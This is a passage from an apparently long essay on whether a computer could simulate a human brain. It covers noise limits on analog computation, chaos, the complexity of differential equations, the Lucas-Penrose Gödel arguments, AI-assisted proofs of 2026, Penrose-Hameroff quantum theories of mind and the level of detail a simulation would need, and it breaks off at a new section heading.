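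Siegelmann and Sontag's network gets its extra power by looking up answers stored in one of its weights beforehand. In a simplified version, suppose all possible programs are numbered, and let *w* be the decimal whose *n*-th digit is 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that contains *w* exactly can solve the halting problem for program *n* by repeatedly multiplying by ten and dropping the whole-number part until it reaches the *n*-th digit. The network does something similar with a list of logic circuits, one for each input length, encoded in the base-nine digits of the weight. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly be uncomputable too, but its digits would be no more useful than coin tosses.

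Even this network gains nothing from infinite precision within a limited time. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a run of *T* steps gives the same output if the weights and the neurons' values are cut to a number of digits proportional to *T*. This works because each step multiplies an existing error by at most a fixed factor. If that factor were ten, a machine using a little over 100 digits could match the network for 100 steps. The network outdoes Turing machines only because it can keep using new, meaningful digits however long it runs. To give a brain this power, a synapse (the junction between two neurons) would have to supply such digits without end.

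### How much precision survives the noise

Real neurons are noisy because heat jostles their molecules and the channels that let ions through the membrane open and close partly at random. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen showed that any amount of noise, however small, reduces networks like Siegelmann and Sontag's, and networks of spiking neurons, to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. This holds even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. The result requires only that the network's state stay within a bounded range, that the noise spread it out reasonably smoothly, and that the answer be right with a probability some fixed amount above one half.

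Noise has this effect because it spreads each state into a distribution of possible states. If two input histories lead to nearly the same distribution, no later step can reliably tell them apart, and a bounded range has room for only finitely many clearly different distributions. Maass and Sontag found in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with bell-curve noise cannot even do everything that finite automata can. Such noise can move the network from any state to any other, so stored information eventually fades.

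The theorem doesn't imply that brains are weak computers, since a laptop has limited memory and so is also strictly a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. The theorem matters because it removes the reason for thinking that a brain needs more than a digital machine can hold. A digital machine can easily imitate the noise with random numbers, as long as the noise's probabilities are computable.

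Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, used the same idea to define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next. For a single quantity whose noise is a fraction ε of its range, this is roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. They conjecture that a physical system with *s* bits of memory can compute only what a Turing machine can compute with a number of bits polynomial in *s*, even if the system runs forever. An earlier paper, *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), warns that the idea is hard to make exact for systems in general.

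This measure gives small numbers for neurons. *Subthreshold Voltage Noise of Rat Neocortical Pyramidal Neurones* (Jacobson and colleagues, 2005) reports that the voltage of cells in slices of rat brain fluctuated randomly by about 0.2 millivolts near −75 millivolts and about 0.5 near −55. The voltage of a neuron that isn't firing varies over some 20 millivolts, so it has between 40 and 100 distinguishable levels, or 5 to 7 bits. The figure may be lower in a living, active brain. *Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (London and colleagues, 2010) estimates that 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of the fluctuation in rat cortex is noise, which would leave only 2 or 3 bits.

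*Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) gives the best-known estimate for synapses. In a small piece of rat hippocampus, Bartol and colleagues found pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells close together and so had shared the same history of signals. The synapses in each pair were nearly the same size. The researchers used the small differences between them to calculate that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. Size is closely related to strength, but the measurement left out a synapse's internal chemistry, so its full state may hold more information.

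An ordinary 32-bit number in a computer has 24 bits of precision, well above all these figures. The extra bits are useful because a program has to calculate more finely than the noise. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage of the resting neuron in the earlier example rises by only 0.15 millivolts in the first step. A program that rounded every voltage to the nearest half millivolt would return it to −70 millivolts after each step, and the neuron would never fire. Making the steps ten times shorter requires only three or four more bits.

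### Chaos and the second copy

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially, until the two histories share only their general character. London and colleagues found signs of this in the cortex of living rats. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect and nothing damped it, the third round would add almost 22,000 spikes. Inhibition limits the total, but the pattern of firing still changes.

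Suppose that errors in a brain simulation grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 decimal digits, so the simulation would stop matching the exact pattern of activity after about 1.6 seconds. Doubling the number of digits would add only another 1.6 seconds, and following one exact history for an hour would take about 36,000 digits for every quantity. A computer can do arithmetic with 36,000 digits, so chaos does not make the history uncomputable. The history is out of reach in practice because nobody could measure a starting voltage that accurately, and noise makes all but the first few digits meaningless anyway.

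Suppose someone copied a brain atom for atom and gave both brains the same sights and sounds. Ion channels would open at different moments in the two, and a synapse might release its chemical signal in one brain but not the other. The two brains would soon fire in different patterns, though both might still recognise the same friend and laugh at the same joke. Even a perfect biological copy would therefore fail a test that required a simulation to predict the original's every spike.

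A fairer standard requires the simulation to follow a *typical* trajectory, one the original brain might just as well have followed. Braverman and colleagues attribute a precise version to the physicist Richard Feynman: a machine supplied with random bits should produce sequences of states with the same probabilities as nature does. Deutsch's definition of a perfect simulation has the same form. Climate models are held to a looser version of this standard. They can reproduce the usual difference between January and July, but not forecast the weather on a given day ten years from now.

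By this standard, noise can make a system easier to simulate. Mathematicians have constructed simple noise-free systems whose long-run statistics are uncomputable. Braverman and colleagues proved that adding any amount of random noise to such a system makes those statistics computable, provided that its possible states form a compact set (roughly, a bounded set that includes its edges). The theorem covers systems with no outside input, but a brain receives input constantly. The result therefore supports the standard but doesn't prove that any particular brain simulation will meet it.

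Landgrebe and Smith confuse the hardware with the program when they contrast chaotic brains with orderly digital machines. Engineers do suppress chaos in a computer's circuits, but a program running on those circuits can be as chaotic as the system it models. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered chaos in a weather simulation on a digital computer. When he restarted the simulation with the number 0.506 in place of 0.506127, the new weather soon bore no resemblance to the old. To handle the brain's interaction with its body and environment, a program can simulate them or exchange signals with real ones.

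A simulation can still fail the looser standard. Random errors that resemble the brain's own noise do little harm, but systematic errors add up. If a program made every increase in synaptic strength during learning slightly too large, the simulated brain might pass every test for a minute but be having seizures after a month.

### How fast the work grows

Differential equations vary widely in how hard they are to solve. Campero and colleagues write that no known numerical method can approximate the solutions of arbitrary differential equations to arbitrary precision. That is true of completely arbitrary equations, but a summary by Kawamura shows that mild conditions make such approximation possible. The summary covers equations of the form *h*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*, *h*(*t*)) over a fixed stretch of time, where a program can compute *g* in polynomial time. The size of the problem is the number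 of digits wanted in the answer.

| Condition on the equation | How hard the solution can be |
|---|---|
| None | Every solution may be uncomputable |
| It has exactly one solution | Computable, but may take arbitrarily long |
| *g* is Lipschitz | Needs only polynomial memory, but may be PSPACE-complete |
| *g* is analytic | Computable in polynomial time |

An equation is Lipschitz if, for some constant *Z*, the rates of change at any two values of *h* differ by at most *Z* times the distance between those values. Two solutions can then separate exponentially but no faster. PSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Almost all experts believe that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

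Polynomial memory is enough because Euler's method only has to store the current value, even though it may need around 2ⁿ steps to get *n* binary digits right. Kawamura showed that in some cases there is probably no real shortcut. The proof builds an equation whose solution evaluates logical formulas such as "there is a value of *x* such that, for every value of *y*, *x* or *y* is true". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The Lipschitz condition makes the feedback in the equation weak, so each digit of the solution can affect only digits much further along. Kawamura arranged the calculation so that this weak feedback is enough, with each stage passing its result to later digits and the final answer appearing far along the expansion.

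Neuron models avoid this problem for two reasons. First, the right-hand side of the integrate-and-fire equation with a steady current is analytic between spikes, which means that a Taylor series describes it around every point. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which model the ion channels using products, quotients and exponentials, are also analytic. Both models therefore belong in the easiest row of the table, or in its equivalent for several variables. Second, Kawamura's equation is hard only when the number of digits required keeps growing. If noise leaves a voltage with fewer than ten meaningful bits, 2ⁿ is at most about a thousand steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

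For longer times, *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) gives a more informative result. It concerns equations in which every rate of change is a polynomial in the variables. The paper measures the work such a system does by the length of the curve its state traces out rather than by elapsed time, because a system can squeeze a long computation into a second by running faster and faster. A digital computer can follow the curve in time polynomial in the curve's length and the number of digits wanted. Conversely, such an equation can carry out any polynomial-time computation along a curve of polynomial length. These equations also describe Claude Shannon's 1941 model of an analog computer, so Shannon's machine, though continuous, is neither more powerful than a Turing machine nor more than polynomially faster.

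The guarantee treats the number of variables as fixed, so it doesn't cover how running time grows with that number. The algorithm in *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2014) takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a brain has at least billions of them. But this exponential growth is a property of one general-purpose algorithm, designed to deliver any accuracy on any such equation. Simulators of neural networks work to a fixed, modest accuracy and exploit the fact that each neuron connects directly to only a small fraction of the others. At each step they update every neuron once and pass on its spikes. If each neuron keeps the same number of connections and fires at the same rate, doubling the number of neurons about doubles the work, as does doubling the simulated time.

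Some questions about a system's distant future are harder. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) examines whether a system that starts in one state will ever reach another. In general, no algorithm can decide this. If the system is robust, meaning that sufficiently small disturbances never change the answer, an algorithm can decide it, but the problem may still be PSPACE-complete. Bournez found the same difficulty in a single polynomial equation, though only under noise that shrinks as the input gets longer, and the noise in a neuron does not shrink in this way. As with the Game of Life, however, a computer can run the system without answering such questions. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, a simulated second takes 10,000 steps and a simulated year about 300 billion. Neuroscientists routinely simulate seconds of activity, and simulating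 a year would repeat the same calculation more times.

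## Do Gödel's theorem or quantum physics put the mind beyond algorithms?

A computer can reproduce everything that neurons do in neuroscientists' usual models. But a well-known argument is meant to prove that no algorithm could do what human mathematicians do. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose also concluded from it that, because mathematicians think with their brains, something in the brain must follow physical laws that no computer can simulate.

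### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to apply. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits the mathematician David Hilbert with the definition of a proof in such a system. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can print all the theorems of a system, one after another, by working through every possible proof.

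A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes this as ruling out a mathematical "theory of everything".

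Turing's work on halting provides an easy example. If we call the system F, we can write a program P that goes through F's proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof that P never stops. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own text.) Suppose F proves that P never stops. P will eventually reach that proof and stop. F can follow any finite run of a program step by step, so it will also prove that P stops, which makes F inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove that P never stops, and P runs forever. The statement "P never stops" is a Gödel sentence of F, or G(F) for short.

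Anyone who follows this reasoning learns that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too, but it cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G(F). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most of the dispute over minds and machines depends on it.

### Lucas's argument and the missing premise

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, held that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so that Gödel's theorem applies to it. The argument runs as follows:

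1. Suppose a machine captures my mathematical reasoning. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly the arithmetical statements I can establish.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. I can see that G(F) is true.
5. So I can establish something that F cannot, and I am not F.
6. The same goes for any other formal system, so no machine captures my reasoning.

Giving the machine G(F) as an extra axiom produces a different system with its own Gödel sentence, and even a rule that adds infinitely many Gödel sentences at once leaves another one out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas saw the argument as a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn.

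Most critics think the argument fails at step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, I would also have to know that F is consistent, and nothing in the argument shows that it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

It is easy to be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that looked evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the program P for Frege's system would find a proof of that sentence and stop. The sentence is therefore false, but someone who applied step 4 to it in 1901 would have thought they saw that it was true.

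Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and drop them when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would derive any statement. That is true of a machine that draws every consequence of its axioms, but some logics stop a contradiction from implying everything, and a contradiction in someone's beliefs might never come to light. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians can prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. However, such proofs rely on assumptions that go beyond the system, and it is hard to see how anyone could check all of their own reasoning from outside it. Finally, Lucas suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. That may be so, but the assumption could still be false.

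Even a person whose reasoning was consistent would have to know which formal system described it. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help write the sentence down, but its truth would still depend on the consistency of a system that nobody understands.

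C. H. Whiteley offered a shorter rebuttal in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can assert it consistently. Lucas's inability doesn't show that other people have a faculty he lacks, and a machine's inability to prove one sentence about itself is a similar limitation. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) goes further and argues from general theorems that the arithmetic Lucas lays claim to is inconsistent.

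### Could the algorithm be sound but unrecognisable?

Penrose was more careful than Lucas. In the first part of *Shadows of the Mind*, his central conclusion is that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths with an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Penrose (1996) replied to nine critics of the book and noted that none had disputed this conclusion. Chalmers (1995) agrees with it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, and a defender of artificial intelligence needs only that possibility.

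Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that any such algorithm can be reduced to axioms and rules of inference. We use the same axioms as F and can see that they are true. We can also see that each basic rule is valid, since mathematicians would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious. So, he concluded, we could recognise F as sound after all.

Putnam and Chalmers both objected that this assumes a short, readable list of rules. Putnam imagined a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone directory. We could write it down and still not know whether it outputs only correct mathematics. Chalmers imagined F as a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". A theorem of logic guarantees that some system of axioms and rules gives the same results, but each rule may be as complicated as the brain, so nobody could tell by looking at it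 whether it was valid.

Penrose accepts that such an algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, yet natural selection worked on ancestors who had no use for set theory. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity to understand, and that this capacity is not computational. The biological point is reasonable, but it doesn't favour either side, because a general ability that happens to work for set theory could just as well be a learning algorithm as something uncomputable.

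### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Lucas or Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems, which concern whether equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose some consistent system F captures everything people could ever prove. Then G(F) is true, but no person could ever prove it. So if there are no truths beyond the reach of human proof, no such system exists. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* explains that the argument compares an idealised mind with an idealised machine, both with unlimited time and paper.

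Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second option. Penrose has said that as a student at Cambridge in the early 1950s, he was disturbed by the thought that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason, and was relieved to learn what the theorem actually said. But the theorem gives no reason to think that people can in principle solve every problem about whole numbers. Without that premise, the either-or statement is compatible with the mind being a machine.

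### The "I am F" argument

Near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* is an argument that most reviewers overlooked, and that Penrose considers the book's main new contribution. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In Penrose's version, slightly simplified:

1. Suppose F captures every method of proof available to me. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My methods are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
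3. So if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, which is exactly what F′ ought to be able to do.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument at first, but eventually blamed the claim in step 2 that I know my own methods are sound. That claim leads to a contradiction even without F. Suppose a perfect reasoner, Ada, is certain that her beliefs are consistent. Let S be the sentence "Ada does not believe S", which can be constructed using Gödel's techniques. Ada reasons: "If I believed S, I would notice that I believed it. But S means that I don't believe it, so my beliefs would be contradictory. My beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe S. That is what S means, so S is true." Ada now believes S, which makes her beliefs contradictory.

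This argument doesn't depend on Ada being a computer. A being with an oracle for the halting problem would run into the same contradiction. Penrose's contradiction is therefore not evidence against "I am F" in particular, since certainty about one's own soundness can produce a contradiction by itself. Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, concludes that we may well be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

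Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if Ada may hold beliefs about anything. He restricts assertions to statements of the form "this program never stops" and describes an imaginary believer that asserts all the true ones and no others. This believer can privately trust its own soundness without contradiction, because S, the sentence that caused the problem, is not of the permitted form. It also isn't a computer, since it solves the halting problem.

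This does show that self-trust need not be paradoxical. However, the "I am F" argument relies on statements, such as "I am F" and "all my methods are sound", that do not say that some program never stops. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to need completely general notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting those notions either invalidate the reasoning or add assumptions that a believer in mechanism can reject. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal system in which truth and provability apply to themselves without paradox. Gödel's either-or statement is provable in that system, but Penrose's argument fails.

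Penrose also defends the claim that our mathematical reasoning is sound by arguing that doubting it would undermine science, which depends on mathematics. That would follow only if science required infallible knowledge. Engineers trust arithmetic because it has worked for thousands of years and nobody has found a contradiction in it. A machine could have the same sort of confidence for the same reasons.

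### Theorems and brains

All these arguments concern an ideal mathematician who never makes an uncorrected mistake, but real mathematicians do. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and asks how purely computational creatures could recognise and strive towards an uncomputable ideal.

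Programs can approach uncomputable ideals. For example, a program could run every possible program side by side, starting with the guess that none of them will stop and correcting each guess that turns out to be wrong. Its guess about any particular program is eventually right and stays right. It has no way to detect when it has finished correcting, and in that respect it resembles the mathematical community. Putnam pointed out that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can revise their guesses in this way.

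A brain simulation would apply rules that describe ion channels and synapses, and its output would be movements and speech, not theorems. The program could apply those rules flawlessly while the simulated mathematician made Kempe's mistake. That mathematician could also say "I can see that G(F) is true", for whatever reasons lead the original to say it. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove about arithmetic, but the system running the simulation does not prove a statement just because the simulated person says it.

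### The AI proofs of 2026

Many people have found the Gödelian argument persuasive for the less formal reason that deep mathematics seems to require an insight that mechanical rule-following could never supply. Penrose has encouraged this impression with examples, including chess positions that a person quickly sees are drawn but that a strong chess program scores for a long time as winning for one side.

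Proofs announced in 2026 count heavily against the idea that hard proofs need uncomputable insight. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. On November 20 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers.

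Claude runs on digital hardware, so everything it does is computable. The Riemann hypothesis has the same form as a Gödel sentence. Mathematicians can write a program that searches for a violation, and the hypothesis is true if and only if that program never stops. Penrose's reply to Chalmers relies on statements of this kind.

Alpöge took part in the work, so one could argue that the essential insight was human, but that is harder to argue in other cases. Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that, since the summer, models given a few sentences of instructions and told not to give up have been able to solve some difficult problems, including ones Goldberg had worked on without success.

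Finding these proofs was always computable. If a statement has a proof in a formal system, a program that tries every possible text in order of length will eventually reach that proof. But the search could take far too long, because even with only two choices for each of 17 million lines, there would be more than 10^5,000,000 texts to try. The new results show that computers can find at least some deep proofs without anything like an exhaustive search. This is evidence about tractability, and it removes one of the main reasons for suspecting that mathematicians have an uncomputable faculty.

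The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in August that nearly all of the most celebrated AI results had been counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object, which a machine can sometimes find by making many attempts. Gowers thought that models lacked a "nose" for when an approach is getting somewhere, partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends from which models might learn it. The Riemann hypothesis is a universal statement, and its proof came three months later. In any case, Gowers expected models to close the gap, and a sense of which approaches are promising is the kind of thing a program can learn.

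The results also bear on Penrose's claim that a sound but unrecognisable algorithm is far-fetched. In 1996 he saw no good reason to expect bottom-up machine learning to find one. Modern models learned this way, and nobody can rewrite what they have learned as a readable list of axioms and rules. They make mistakes, so they aren't sound and mathematicians check their work with Lean. But they show that an algorithm can have mathematical ability even if its builders cannot survey it.

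These proofs do not affect Lucas's logical argument. Lean's logic is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, which Lean cannot prove if that logic is consistent. A believer in Lucas's argument can point to this sentence as confidently as before. But a language model can also write that Lean's logic is probably consistent and that its Gödel sentence is therefore probably true, because the model's output is not limited to what Lean can prove. Critics found the gap in Lucas's argument decades before any of these proofs existed.

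The proofs also don't settle whether the machines understand anything. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a December 2026 essay by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from. Seventeen million lines of code that nobody can read don't meet that standard. Goldberg makes a similar complaint, comparing a Lean proof to directions that specify every footstep and every pebble to avoid, which get you there without teaching you the route.

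De Toffoli and Duede's essay does not support Penrose's claim that *understanding* is uncomputable, because it is about what a proof gives its human readers. An unreadable proof may come from a process that understands nothing, or from one that understands a great deal but explains it badly. If a model later produces a version that mathematicians can read and teach, it will meet the essay's standard without having done anything uncomputable.

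### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose's proposal about physics begins with a gap in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combined state in which it has no single position. Left alone, the superposition changes according to an equation that a computer can solve. When someone measures the particle, the superposition appears to collapse to a single position. In the standard theory, that position is random. Physicists disagree about what the collapse is, or whether it really happens.

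Penrose suggests that it is a real event caused by gravity. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways at once, and Penrose thinks this is unstable. The superposition should last for a time of about

τ = ħ/*E*

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. An electron could stay in superposition for longer than the age of the universe, while a cat would collapse almost at once. Penrose calls the process objective reduction.

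A program can imitate random collapses with random numbers, but Penrose thinks the outcome isn't random. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he thinks that an influence built into the smallest-scale geometry of space and time selects the outcome, and that no algorithm can reproduce this influence.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this quantum process might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help shape cells and move materials inside them. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin. According to the theory Penrose and Hameroff developed in the 1990s, tubulins enter a shared superposition, which other proteins "orchestrate" until it collapses, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness and influences when neurons fire. They estimated that some 20 billion tubulins would have to take part for a collapse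 to occur every 25 milliseconds, matching a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second.

This theory is only loosely connected to Gödel's theorem. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls Lucas's argument a dead horse but treats the quantum theory as completely separate. Penrose also says there are independent reasons for the theory. Those reasons might support a role for quantum physics in the brain, or a gravitational collapse of the quantum state, but the Gödelian argument is the only reason to make the collapse *uncomputable*, as Chalmers observed in 1995. Nobody has proposed an equation for how the outcome is selected. Chalmers also doubts that the theory would explain consciousness, since it is no clearer why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience than why computations should.

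### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

Superpositions are easily destroyed by a process called decoherence. If a tubulin deflects a passing molecule in a direction that depends on the tubulin's position, the molecule carries away a record of that position, and the superposition stops having observable effects. Quantum engineers limit decoherence by cooling their machines to near absolute zero and isolating them from their surroundings. The brain, by contrast, is warm and wet, and its proteins vibrate constantly.

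In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how fast decoherence would be in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and resting would have those ions in two places at once. Collisions with other ions and water molecules would destroy such a superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark calculated a time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule.

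Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. His microtubule superposition involved charges about 24 nanometres apart, whereas in Penrose and Hameroff's theory parts of a protein shift by much less than the width of an atom. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to experience. Their corrected estimate was that the superpositions last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might shield the microtubule and make them last about a thousand times longer.

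| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a neuron both firing and resting (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decoherence of a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence of a microtubule (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with the proposed shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Changes in neural activity | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

The reply is a fair criticism of Tegmark's microtubule figure. But even the corrected estimate is at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds, so the theory depends on the shielding, for which there is little evidence. The reply also does not address Tegmark's figure for whole neurons, and Penrose accepts that neuron firing is classical. The physicist Stanley Klein noted in 1995 that this severely limits any quantum activity extending across the brain, since neurons communicate mainly by firing.

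Experiments have since found some quantum effects in microtubules, though on a very different scale. Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported in 2023 that energy from ultraviolet light travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, farther than they had expected, and that two anaesthetics reduced the distance. Nathan Babcock and colleagues found in 2024 that tubulin emitted light more efficiently when assembled into microtubules, which they attributed to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. Such emission ends within billionths of a second.

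Also in 2024, a group led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took about 69 seconds longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules have something to do with anaesthesia, but the drug alters the cell's skeleton and transport system, so it could delay unconsciousness in many ways that don't involve superpositions. None of these experiments measured a superposition lasting milliseconds or tested whether a collapse is uncomputable.

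Physicists have separately tested gravitational collapse, which in some versions makes particles jiggle slightly and give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had found too little radiation for the simplest version to be true. Penrose's own version may not predict any radiation, so this result doesn't rule it out.

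### Uncomputable collapse and ordinary coherence

The objection that "the brain is a quantum system" covers two claims that people often conflate, though they have very different consequences for simulation. If the brain depends on an uncomputable collapse, no computer can simulate it in general. Even Deutsch's universal quantum computer could not, because it obeys standard quantum mechanics, which includes no such collapse.

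If the brain uses only ordinary quantum coherence, meaning superpositions that last long enough to affect how it works, it is still computable. Simulating it on an ordinary computer could require exponentially growing resources, as simulating large numbers of qubits does, but a quantum computer would avoid that growth. Simulating the 20 billion tubulins in Penrose and Hameroff's theory would require at least 20 billion reliable qubits, which is infeasible today but not intractable.

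Coherence doesn't always cause exponential growth, either. When a single packet of light energy is spread over *n* molecules, describing where it might be takes only *n* numbers, one for each molecule. A laptop can easily handle the 100,000 numbers needed for 100,000 molecules. The energy transfer and superradiance that experimenters have seen in microtubules are largely of this simple kind, so even if they mattered for thought, they would not make a brain intractable to simulate.

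Quantum mechanics does affect the brain, because it determines the shapes of proteins and the rates of chemical reactions. But if superpositions in neurons vanish within 10⁻¹³ seconds, only probabilities remain on the timescale of a spike, such as the chance that an ion channel will open in the next tenth of a millisecond. Neuroscientists can measure these probabilities directly, and a program can use the measured values without simulating quantum mechanics.

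## Which level of detail would a simulation need?

A model of an ion channel can use measured probabilities in place of quantum mechanics. The feasibility of brain simulation depends largely on whether similar shortcuts exist for the rest of the cell. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and programs that track atoms individually usually advance about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. Simulating one second of brain activity would therefore take about 10⁴¹ updates to individual atoms. A machine that made a billion billion updates a second would need about three million billion years, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so the task is tractable but far from feasible. Following the exact quantum state of all those particles would be intractable, at least on an ordinary computer. The argument for brain simulation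 therefore requires a coarser level of description that still predicts what the brain will do.

### A level that predicts itself

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say a system has scale separation when its processes differ enough in size, speed or energy that a model can predict the larger ones without tracking the smaller ones. For example, an accurate model of how a laser's light builds up and fades need not follow the laser's atoms. Their example of a system without scale separation is turbulence, in which small eddies affect large ones.

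*Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more exact version. Let *s* be the complete physical state of a brain and *s*′ its state a moment later. Let *A*(*s*) be the part of *s* that a model keeps, such as a list of the neurons now firing. A program simulates the brain at this level if it can always compute *A*(*s*′) from *A*(*s*). No program can do this if two brains with the same *A*(*s*) can differ in *A*(*s*′). Suppose two brains are identical, with the same neurons firing, except that one contains a lot of alcohol. Their next spikes will differ, so a list of firing neurons is not enough, but a list that also includes the concentration of alcohol might be.

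No real system meets this condition perfectly. One reader of the essay pointed out that even a laptop fails it, because a loose wire can change what the laptop does. A brain is noisy, so *A*(*s*) only has to determine the probabilities of what comes next. A model can therefore replace any detail whose effects look random with noise of the same kind.

### Chips and brains

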